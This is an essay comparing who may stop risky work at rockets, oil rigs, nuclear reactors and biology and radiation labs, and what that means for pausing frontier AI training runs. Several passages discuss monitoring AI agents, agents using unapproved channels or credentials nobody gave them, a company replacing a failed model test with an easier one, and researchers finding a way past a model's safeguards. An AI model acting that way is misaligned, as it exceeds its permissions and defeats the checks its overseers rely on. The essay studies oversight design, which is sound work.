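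Written limits make such an order easier to give. People agree on them before the launch, when nobody is yet hoping that a rocket drifting off course will recover. Once the rocket crosses a limit, the officer can destroy it without having to prove that it will hit a town. Challenger's engineers had no agreed temperature limit to cite when they argued for a delay on the eve of the launch. An officer who follows the rule also has a good defence afterwards, even if the rocket might have corrected itself. Reactor operators have written limits for shutting down a reactor for similar reasons. Some rockets now carry computers that apply the limits and destroy the vehicle without a human command, which is possible only because someone has stated the limits exactly.

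A rule that any unexplained pressure meant a failed test could have ended the argument on the Deepwater Horizon. But fixed criteria can also mislead. The BP supervisor who had doubted the bladder effect relied on the permit, which called for a test on the kill line. He saw no flow from that line for 30 minutes, which passed the written test, and took this as proof that the well was secure even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch.

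### Who is on the job during a training run?

On a rig, the people on the job are the people aboard, but a training run has no such boundary. Software does most of the monitoring and filters which events people see, and the engineers on call may know as little about a run's purpose as the mudlogger knew about the pressure test. The first person to notice a problem may be someone reading the agents' logs the next morning, perhaps in another city. A company that wanted to let anyone on the job stop a run would have to give that authority to everyone with access to the run's data.

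The monitoring software could also have the power to pause a run, much as computers on some rockets can end a flight. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is a partial version that leaves the pause to people. Automatic pauses would need written criteria, such as an agent reaching an unapproved internet address, an agent using a password nobody had given it, or the monitoring itself going down. A rule against unapproved channels between agents would have stopped OpenAI's hacking test on June 27, whatever the on-call staff thought of the danger, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand. A rocket's danger to the public depends largely on where it would come down, and nobody has found a measure that simple for a model.

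A short pause disrupts a large training project less than the project's size might suggest. Engineers already expect interruptions, mostly from failures of chips and other equipment. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day on average, yet spent over 90% of that time training. After each interruption, the run resumes from its latest saved checkpoint.

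Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every half hour. Stopping it for an hour wastes $200,000 of computing, plus about $50,000 of work done since the last checkpoint. If the run might cause a billion dollars of harm, the pause is worth its $250,000 cost whenever it lowers the chance of that harm by more than one in 4,000. At that price, a company could treat a pause much as Toyota treats a pull of the cord, and let junior staff order one.

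On the same figures, a longer pause of two weeks would waste about $67 million of computing unless the company found other work for the chips. Rivals would gain ground in the meantime. Stopping the training also does not shut down agents already running elsewhere, or undo anything they have done on other people's computers.

Checkpoints can make a stop look less disruptive than it is, because a checkpoint preserves everything the model has learned, including dangerous behaviour. If training has rewarded such behaviour for three weeks, restarting from this morning's checkpoint brings it back. Removing it may mean returning to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and losing three weeks of work. Under an American-style stop-work rule, the engineer who ordered the pause has no say in which checkpoint the team restarts from.

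## How do nuclear reactors separate expert review from the power to decide?

At nuclear reactors, as on oil platforms, the power to stop is separate from the power to restart. The people who review a decision are also separate from those who make it. Several groups of experts examine an American reactor's design, changes and accidents, but most can only advise. The plant's managers and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decide what to approve.

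### From the control room to the regulator

The NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a training manual, lists a shift manager, a unit supervisor and unit operators among the crew. The NRC examines and licenses the people at the controls individually, so they answer to the regulator as well as to their employer. Under a long-standing industry standard, an operator must shut the reactor down, without having to convince a manager first, if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy or if a reading passes a set limit and the automatic shutdown fails.

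Restarting takes longer because staff have to work out why the reactor shut down, and management then has to decide whether it is ready. If the reactor exceeded one of the safety limits in its licence, only the NRC can let it restart. In February 2021 a fuel element overheated at a government research reactor in Maryland, and the NRC did not allow a restart until March 2023.

Each power station also has its own review committee, usually made up of the heads of departments such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection. The committee reviews procedures, changes and incidents, and makes recommendations to the plant manager. Although its members know the plant very well, they work for the manager. The NRC's model rules of the 1980s let the manager overrule the committee, but required the company's vice president and independent review board to be notified of the disagreement in writing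 within 24 hours.

The independent review board is less involved in the plant's daily work. A 1976 industry standard required the board to have at least five members, and the people who ran the plant had to be in the minority at every meeting. Many companies also pay outside experts to serve on it. The board advises a senior executive and may meet only a few times a year, so it is better placed to notice a pattern of small failures than to stop a job that is about to start.

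The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant and can order a reactor to shut down. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

### Which changes can a plant approve itself?

A reactor would hardly ever run if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve every new valve. Section 50.59 of the federal regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), divides decisions about changes between the plant and the NRC. The division depends on the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the reactor, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it can.

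A plant may change its equipment or procedures, or run a test that the report does not describe, without asking the NRC. But it must first establish that the change or test does not require new operating limits in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. Four criteria concern more than minimal increases in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment. Two more apply if the change could cause a type of accident that nobody has analysed or a malfunction with a new result. Another applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

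The eighth criterion applies when a plant's operator departs from the calculation method in the plant's safety analysis. Without this criterion, the operator could hide a danger by switching to a less strict method. An AI company could similarly replace a test that its model had failed with an easier one.

A plant's operator can probably approve replacing a pump with a newer one that is just as reliable and pumps the same amount. But the operator needs the NRC's agreement before running the reactor with a backup pump disconnected, if doing so could cause an accident nobody has analysed.

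The company that runs the plant decides for itself whether a change meets any of the criteria, which is a weakness. But it has to keep a written record of its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so an inspector can later find a bad decision.

The rule works because engineers can compare a proposed change with a detailed analysis of the existing plant. AI companies have no equivalent analysis for a frontier training run, so a company that copied the rule would have trouble saying what counted as a "minimal" increase in risk.

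### The advisers whose reports are public

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a federal panel of up to 15 experts whom the NRC's commissioners appoint for four-year terms. According to the NRC, the committee's legal role is to advise the commissioners on reactor hazards and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. It does not issue or refuse licences.

In a recent application for four reactors in Texas, the committee reviewed the unusual features that affected safety and reported to the commissioners on October 16, 2026. That same month, the agency's staff gave their own technical assessment in NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) and recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for a construction permit. The committee and the staff both gave expert judgement, but the commissioners kept the power to decide.

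The committee got its legal standing after the government ignored its advice. In June 1956 it reported that there was too little information to be sure a new kind of reactor could run safely at a site near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications.

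Congress could have given the committee a veto but chose to make its advice public instead. Officials can still reject the advice, but the public can see when they do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, keeps its proceedings confidential.

Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radioactivity escaped. A metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The accident shows that the committee was right to be uneasy, but not that it had foreseen what would go wrong.

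The committee's role is now shrinking. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced a rule in November 2026 to write a similar limit into its regulations. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant objections. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would use the committee's expertise where it mattered most and help the agency make timely decisions. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also welcomed it.

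There is a good argument for keeping scarce experts off routine questions, but someone has to decide which questions are routine before the committee has looked at them. The trade publication E&E News reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, had joined an NRC steering board for the reforms. The reforms set 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs. The White House replied that regulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades. Whichever side is right, a government can weaken its advisers by sending them fewer questions and giving them less time to answer, even if it dismisses no one.

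### Research reactors and their experiments

A research reactor is a closer parallel to experimental training runs than a power reactor is, because scientists keep running new experiments in it, while a power reactor does much the same thing every day. A sample in the core can overheat, leak, or change the reactor's power by absorbing neutrons, so a committee reviews new experiments before they begin.

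The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, states in its 2016 requirements for research reactors that the organisation running a reactor must have a safety committee independent of the reactor manager. The members should be experts in different fields, and some may come from outside the organisation. The committee advises on the reactor's safety, including proposed experiments that could affect it. Experiments of major safety significance must also go to the regulator.

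The American standard ANSI/ANS-15.1 is more specific. It requires the committee to have at least three members, who together must cover a broad range of expertise. The head of the organisation, such as a university's president, appoints them. The committee must meet at least once a year with at least half its members present, and the reactor's operating staff may not be a majority of those attending.

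Under this standard, the committee must review every new type of experiment that could affect the reaction or release radioactivity. The experiment then needs written approval from the reactor's director, who can give it without the committee's agreement. Some universities also require the committee to approve new experiments. A substantial change to an approved experiment needs both the review and the director's approval again, but a reactor supervisor may approve a minor change.

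The standard's test of independence is fairly weak. All of the members may come from the university that owns the reactor, and up to half of those at a meeting may be people who operate the reactor. This makes it easy to find members who understand the experiment. The test mainly protects against a scientist or an operator approving their own idea. It would do less to stop a university that badly wanted the experiment to go ahead.

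### An engineer in the control room with no command

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the NRC to separate expertise from command inside the control room too. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Based on their instruments, the operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours later, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve, and the crew closed a second valve behind it, but the core was already badly damaged.

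That year the NRC required plants to add a shift technical advisor, an engineer who could help the crew understand unexpected events. The advisor was not to work the controls or command the operation. The licensed operators kept command so that everyone would know whose orders to follow.

Bley, an engineer who served on the ACRS, defends this separation in *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*. Bley had read many incident reports while in the US nuclear navy. In those reports, senior officers who watched an emergency without taking part often gave the crew a hint that helped end it, but "things often fell apart" when the officers took over themselves.

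The NRC warned in *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981) that crews were not routinely consulting their advisors about possible safety problems, and that many plants had not properly defined the advisors' duties. In 1993, according to the NRC's *Issue 175*, the advisor was only on call at 20 of the 79 sites with a separate advisor, so the NRC doubted that these advisors could keep track of the plant's condition. Some plants also had the advisor lead the fire brigade during an emergency, when the crew would most need advice.

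In an early experiment, advisors had no significant effect on how well crews handled simulated emergencies. *Simulator experiments* (1984) describes how 16 two-person crews dealt with four emergencies, eight of the crews with an advisor's help and eight without. With so few crews, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The industry had also anticipated these emergencies and written procedures for them, while the advisor's post exists mainly for events that nobody has anticipated.

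At workshops the NRC held for 60 utility staff, participants thought an engineer with strong operating experience could help crews, but they did not consider a degree essential. Some would have preferred another senior operator.

In 1985 the NRC let plants merge the two jobs if a senior operator had suitable engineering qualifications. Jesse Ebersole, who then chaired the ACRS, had objected the year before. Merging the jobs would put the knowledge and the authority in one person, but the crew would lose someone who could look at the problem from outside.

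Later research partly supports Ebersole. Bley describes an experiment, published in 2020, by Kaarstad, Nystad and colleagues at the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme. They compared three places for the advisor: at the senior operator's desk, at the next desk with separate displays, and in another room. Crews with an advisor in the control room showed groupthink, the tendency of a close team to settle on one explanation and ignore evidence against it. Crews whose advisor sat in another room did not, and those advisors were also better independent observers.

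The crews preferred to have the advisor beside them because the senior operator could then use the advisor as extra help. A safety specialist who sits with a training team could easily start helping to fix the run in the same way, and gradually stop questioning it.

NRC staff gave the Halden result little weight because the groupthink had done no harm in the experiment. Bley thought that was luck, and compared the staff's reasoning with NASA's confidence in O-rings that had eroded but not yet failed. But he agreed that NuScale, which had a new small-reactor design, could do without the post. Its operators can shut down a troublesome reactor with a simple action and leave it to cool without pumps. An independent observer is most useful when the crew has to keep a confusing system running while working out what is wrong.

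### The test at Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, staff at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the reactor's cooling pumps. The station had run earlier versions of the test in 1982, 1984 and 1985. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) includes a Soviet commission's finding that it was wrong to treat these as purely electrical tests, because they changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection. The commission thought the reactor's designers and the regulator should have had to approve the tests, but the rules of the time did not require it.

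The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds that the plant had sent its plans to the regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as permission. The two accounts are compatible, since a plant can submit a plan without being required to. Either way, the test went ahead without a proper independent review. If the rules had required written approval, the lack of a reply would have counted as a refusal.

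An electricity controller in Kiev asked the plant to delay the test, and the reactor spent much of the day at about half power. Shortly after midnight its power fell almost to nothing. The plan called for 700 megawatts, but the crew could raise the power only to 200, and only by withdrawing nearly all of the control rods. They changed the plan on the spot and went ahead with the test.

The operators at Chernobyl had the power to shut down the reactor, and at 1:23 a.m. one of them pressed the emergency button. The control rods were meant to slow the reaction, but their graphite ends pushed water out of the lower core and briefly sped up the reaction instead. The reactor exploded within seconds. The IAEA's experts thought the rods were probably decisive, but they could not be certain what started the surge.

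The experts who built the reactor knew about this fault. Staff had discovered it in 1983 at a similar plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise. The operators at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was to withdraw so many rods. The IAEA's experts concluded that an independent review of the design would surely have exposed its defects.

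A review of the test plan alone might not have prevented the accident. The Soviet commission judged that the plan and the plant's other instructions were enough to run the test safely under the intended conditions. A committee could have approved a test at 700 megawatts and had no say when the crew ran it at 200. The IAEA's experts wanted staff to stop a test whenever its procedure proved unworkable, and to assess any change before continuing. For a training run, that would mean a new review if engineers changed the rewards or gave the model new tools during the run.

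The other layers did not help. The plant's chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system, although the experts doubt that this affected the accident. The Soviet regulator was not independent and was too weak to resist pressure to produce electricity.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The American system nearly failed at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, even though it had a strong, legally independent regulator. In early 2001, engineers at another plant found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. A cracked tube could break off and let coolant escape. In August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their lids by the end of the year.

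FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the reactor running until it shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. In November 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but they never issued it. After several meetings, the two sides agreed that the reactor could run until February 16.

In March, workers repairing the tubes found a cavity in the lid. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches (15 cm) of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick, which was never designed to hold back the pressure, was doing so. The NRC later estimated that the lining might have given way after another two to 13 months of operation.

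The plant's staff had seen warning signs for years. Rust-coloured acid had run down the lid, and particles of rust had repeatedly clogged air filters. Management had put off cutting larger openings that would let workers inspect and clean the lid properly. In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that the rules required. The plant's review committee and the company's independent board missed the problem. The ACRS had no formal say in when a particular plant had to shut down.

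The NRC had the power to close the plant and had drafted an order to do so. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The NRC had also in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would act, although a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe would have been enough. The NRC's chairman at the time disputed the inspector general's conclusions. Thiokol's engineers had likewise been expected to prove danger on the night before the Challenger launch.

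The staff also had bad information. In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in late 2001, and paid $28 million. FirstEnergy supplied much of the evidence that the NRC's officials used when they decided to let the reactor run, even though it did not appoint or pay them and could not dismiss them.

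## What can biosafety and radiation safety officers stop?

The expert committees at nuclear reactors mostly advise, but in American biology laboratories a committee has to approve many experiments before they begin. The biosafety officer who inspects those laboratories has no federal power to stop an experiment, while a hospital's radiation safety officer can stop unsafe work. Both officers work beside the people they oversee, as a safety specialist at an AI company does.

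### The biosafety officer and the committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, sets safety conditions for genetic engineering at the institutions it supports. Its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (NIH, 2024) rank microbes in four risk groups and laboratories in four biosafety levels. Risk group 4 contains the most dangerous microbes, and biosafety level 4 is the strictest.

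An institution must appoint a biological safety officer if it does genetic engineering at level 3 or 4, grows engineered organisms in volumes above 10 litres, or works with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population faster than normal inheritance would. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents, plans for spills, gives advice on safety and security, and reports serious problems. The listed duties do not include stopping an experiment, but the list is not exhaustive and an institution can add to it.

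The Institutional Biosafety Committee has the power to approve experiments. It must have at least five members, who together know enough about genetic engineering to judge its safety. At least two must represent the surrounding community, such as local health officials, and have no other connection with the institution. The biosafety officer is also a member.

Most experiments that add genes to disease-causing microbes need the committee's approval before they start. A few of the riskiest also need NIH's approval. Some of the safest can start as soon as the scientist notifies the committee, which reviews them afterwards. If the Guidelines do not cover an experiment, the committee cannot authorise it until NIH decides what containment it needs. New kinds of experiment are therefore blocked by default, and an AI company could treat unfamiliar training methods the same way.

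### One experiment, from proposal to trouble

Suppose a scientist wants to make the bacterium that causes tuberculosis glow, to see how quickly a drug kills it. She first works out what containment she needs, which for a risk group 3 bacterium is normally a level 3 laboratory. She then sends the committee a signed form describing the new gene, where it comes from, how she will insert it and how she will contain the result.

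The biosafety committee independently assesses the containment and checks the researcher's laboratory, procedures and staff training. She may answer its questions but not take part in the decision. She cannot begin without the committee's approval and must go back to it before changing the experiment. The crew at Chernobyl did not have to consult a committee like this before changing their test plan.

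NIH would also have to agree if she wanted to use a lower biosafety level because she had weakened the bacterium. She would need approval from NIH's director to make the bacterium resistant to a drug if tuberculosis was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. NIH would first publish the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment.

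Suppose the original experiment goes ahead, and in the third month the officer finds that the laboratory's ventilation has failed. The scientist must correct any condition that might release the bacterium. The officer must report the problem to the committee and the institution, and it must be reported to NIH within 30 days, or immediately if someone may have been exposed. If the scientist carried on without proper containment, she would break the terms of her approval. But the Guidelines do not list halting the experiment among the functions of the officer or the committee.

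Institutions can fill this gap themselves. *Suspension and Termination of Previously Approved Research* (Cox, 2009) sets out the procedure at Mississippi State University. The committee's chair, the biosafety officer and the vice president for research can each, acting alone, immediately suspend research that breaks the rules or unexpectedly threatens serious harm. Ending the research permanently requires a committee vote.

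Federal rules let the committees that oversee research on people and on animals suspend work they have approved. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety, asked NIH in March 2026 to give biosafety committees clear, comparable authority.

### Why the radiation officer has more power

American hospitals need a licence to treat patients with radioactive material. Section 35.24 of the federal regulations requires licensed hospitals to give their radiation safety officer enough authority, time and resources to "stop unsafe operations" (FindLaw, *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*). An officer who finds a radioactive source outside its shielding can order staff to stop without waiting for a committee. Illinois state law grants the same power in the same words (Illinois General Assembly, *Title 32*).

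| | Biosafety officer | Radiation safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint one | Institutions doing genetic engineering at level 3 or 4, above 10 litres, or with gene drives | Licensed medical users of radioactive material |
| Routine work | Inspects, investigates accidents, advises | Identifies problems; starts, recommends or provides corrections |
| Power to stop work | Not listed; the institution may add it | Management must grant it |
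| After a problem | Reports to the committee and the institution | Verifies that staff have corrected it |
| Source of the rule | Condition of NIH funding | Condition of a licence |

This difference in power probably has more to do with the law than with expertise, since both officers are specialists in the hazard they oversee. A hospital needs government permission to use radioactive material, and the regulator can attach conditions to that permission. NIH mainly funds research, and its usual threat is to withhold the funding.

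Radiation is also easier to measure. A radiation safety officer can compare a meter reading with a legal limit in minutes, whereas a biology laboratory may learn that a microbe has escaped only when somebody falls ill. AI companies have no simple measure of a model's danger, so their position is closer to the biology laboratory's.

Management appoints the radiation officer, and section 35.24 does not prohibit dismissing one, although other federal rules forbid retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns. The section also does not specify who may restart stopped work. However, the officer's right to verify corrections gives them some influence over the restart, which the offshore oil worker who stops a job lacks.

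The hospital must put the officer's authority in writing. It must keep that document and the officer's signed agreement to be responsible for the programme for as long as it holds the licence, according to CustomsMobile's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs*. A manager who later claimed that the officer had no right to stop a treatment would be contradicting the hospital's own records.

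Hospitals with several kinds of radioactive treatment also need a radiation safety committee, which includes the radiation safety officer, a user of each kind of treatment, a nurse and a manager. Federal rules don't require outsiders on this committee, whose officer can stop work. They do require them on the biosafety committee, which has no listed power to stop work.

### Colleagues reviewing colleagues

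The smallest permitted biosafety committee has five members, three of whom can be colleagues of the scientist whose work they are reviewing. Members may not review a project if they expect to work on it or have a direct financial interest in it. But the rule does not exclude the scientist's friends, or members whose own proposals the same committee will soon review.

ABSA surveyed biosafety professionals in 2025 and 2026 and published their anonymous comments. One compared the system to foxes guarding a hen house, because the official who recruits star scientists and hands out their grant money may also oversee their compliance. Another wanted a law that would stop managers from overriding a safety officer and, after a serious breach, require an outside regulator to agree before work resumed.

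Others replied, in effect, that outsiders could not judge the work. One wrote that people with little hands-on experience should not make decisions about risk group 3 microbes. In a comment with 12 "likes", someone warned against an administrator with "absolutely zero lab experience" rubber-stamping approvals. They also objected to approvals "with no external oversight", so they wanted both expertise and an outside check.

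The outside members can supply only part of that check, because they can ask why a laboratory wants to lower its containment but may have to rely on the scientists present to judge the answer. ABSA International also complained that NIH's limits on how far away these members may live, and on possible conflicts of interest, leave too few eligible people willing to serve.

The comments show what worries some professionals, but not how common the problems are. Better evidence is hard to assemble because incident records are scattered among institutions. Under the current rules, the public can get the reports sent to NIH through freedom-of-information requests (NIH, 2026). Even a complete set would include only the incidents that institutions chose to report.

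In one such incident, in February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to the microbe. The university did not tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that regulated its work with the most dangerous pathogens, until April 2007, when a watchdog group was already asking for its records. The CDC suspended all of the university's work with those pathogens in June 2007, and the university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

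The Texas A&M case supports giving someone outside the institution the power to stop work, because the CDC used that power once it learned of the problems. But an outside regulator depends heavily on being told. Registration with the CDC did not prevent the problems at Texas A&M, although one respondent to ABSA's survey thought registered laboratories were safer because CDC inspectors visit them.

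### The ban on dangerous pathogen research

Since 2025 the US government has taken more control over gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or stronger abilities. A policy that relied heavily on scientists and their institutions to identify risky experiments was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order was also meant to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

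The government argued for independent oversight. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight. But writing a clearer rule took much longer than planned. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The government did not finish one until July 2026.

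The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to useful drugs. Federal agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society and either seeks one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, an agency can fund it after a federal review.

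The process still begins with the scientist, who must decide whether the policy covers the experiment and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional review group weigh the risks and benefits and plan precautions. The group needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include members of the local community but does not require it, so this group may have fewer outside members than a biosafety committee.

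A new federal body of officials and experts then reviews the plan, normally within 90 days. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new assessments "independent" and "top-down", but the reviewers only make recommendations, and the funding agency decides. Like the nuclear regulator's advisory committee, the reviewers can make their disagreement public, in their case through an annual report on their recommendations.

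The scientist is responsible for stopping an experiment midway. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist is often the first to notice an unexpected result, but also has the most to lose from stopping.

Penalties are meant to correct for this. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. In terms of the earlier example, the penalty raises the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears. It works only if someone is likely to discover the failure. Funding agencies check scientists' declarations about proposals under consideration, and the federal review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

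The policy works mainly through government funding, so it cannot stop a company that uses only its own money. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. Frontier AI companies mostly pay for their own training runs, so a government could not control those runs by withholding grants either.

As of December 2026, the new system is still incomplete. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their review groups. Federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments stays suspended until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place.

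### Has authority moved to the government?

NIH also plans to replace the Guidelines. It published a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) in August and took comments until October 19. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the 2024 Guidelines still apply.

The draft would give the government more control over some work. It covers all research with natural microbes that cause human disease, as well as engineered ones, at any institution with NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. NIH would have to approve each institution's written assurance that it will follow the rules. NIH could restrict or withdraw that approval, and so could stop all of an institution's research with these microbes.

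Decisions about less dangerous work would move to a lower level. Unlike under the current rules, a single committee member could approve experiments such as those with well-understood cell lines. Once NIH had agreed to lower containment for a particular kind of risk group 3 or 4 research, committees could approve later requests themselves. One respondent to ABSA's survey reported that their committee's chair thought a single member or the biosafety officer could handle 75% of its work. That would leave the committee more time for the riskier remaining quarter, provided someone sorted the proposals correctly.

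Institutions would also have to post committee minutes and incident reports online, which would make it easier to judge how well the committees work. In a June presentation, NIH (2026) had said it wanted to "empower" the committees and bring them into line with those that oversee research on people and animals. Yet the draft lists no power to suspend research for either the committee or the biosafety officer. Unless the final version adds one, that power will still depend on each institution's rules.

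Authority has therefore moved to the government for the most dangerous experiments and is moving towards individual reviewers for the safest. In both cases, the scientist still judges first how dangerous the experiment is, and a mistake can keep it from reaching the people who can refuse it.

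## Should someone outside the company hold the veto?

An AI company's chief executive can usually dismiss the head of pretraining, the safety lead and the officer who signs the approval forms. Even if their judgement is good, none of them is independent of the chief executive when they object to a run. One remedy is to give the veto to someone the company neither appoints nor pays. The usual objections are that outsiders know too little, act too slowly and may have political motives.

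### Why an outsider, and why not

Managers can ignore a warning from their own staff. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI employees' concerns about model security had gone unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Company emails showed that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

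Chief executives aren't independent either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf concluded that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

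The first objection to an outside veto is that outsiders know less about the model than company staff do. An outside tester who clears a model assumes that the tests cover every way it could do harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that for misuse, this means finding every route that a well-funded attacker could find. The assumption is even harder to justify for a model acting on its own, because the model may notice routes that no human has thought of. Company staff have the same difficulty, but they can at least watch the model every day.

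Delay is expensive. The new federal review of risky biology experiments normally takes up to 90 days. If a similar review delayed the 100,000-chip run from the earlier example by 90 days, the company would waste about $432 million on idle chips. It could avoid most of that by applying early or finding other work for the chips, but it can't apply early for a change it decides on halfway through a run.

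Political motives are harder to plan for. An official the company cannot fire may still answer to a president who wants American companies to win the AI race, or who has quarrelled with one of them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to Duball, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to empower the staff who keep those models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review reports on their controls.

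The promise to empower staff comes closest to a veto. A company could keep that promise by letting a safety team halt training runs, but it could also keep it by buying the team better monitoring software.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and let the companies police themselves. Trump also doubted that outsiders could police them, saying it was very hard to "get into these models" because they were so complex.

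The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

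The five pledges remain voluntary, and none gives anyone the power to stop a run. The internal team works for the company. A board can stop a run under its ordinary powers, but its committee's only role under the accord is to review compliance.

The auditor is the only outsider on the list, and the company will choose and pay the auditor. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors have some power because the law requires public companies to publish audited accounts, and investors are alarmed when an auditor refuses to approve them. No American law requires a clean safety audit before a training run. The deadlines also don't cover when the auditors must finish, so a run could start and end before the first audit is complete.

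Auditors also need records that staff made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. An auditor who arrived at OpenAI in August, for example, would have needed to know what the on-call staff saw on June 27, before anyone knew the outcome.

### The order that took two models offline

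The US government has already stopped a company from offering its best models, within days of their release. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

On June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but develops competing models. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

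Amodei argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported from a copy that it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

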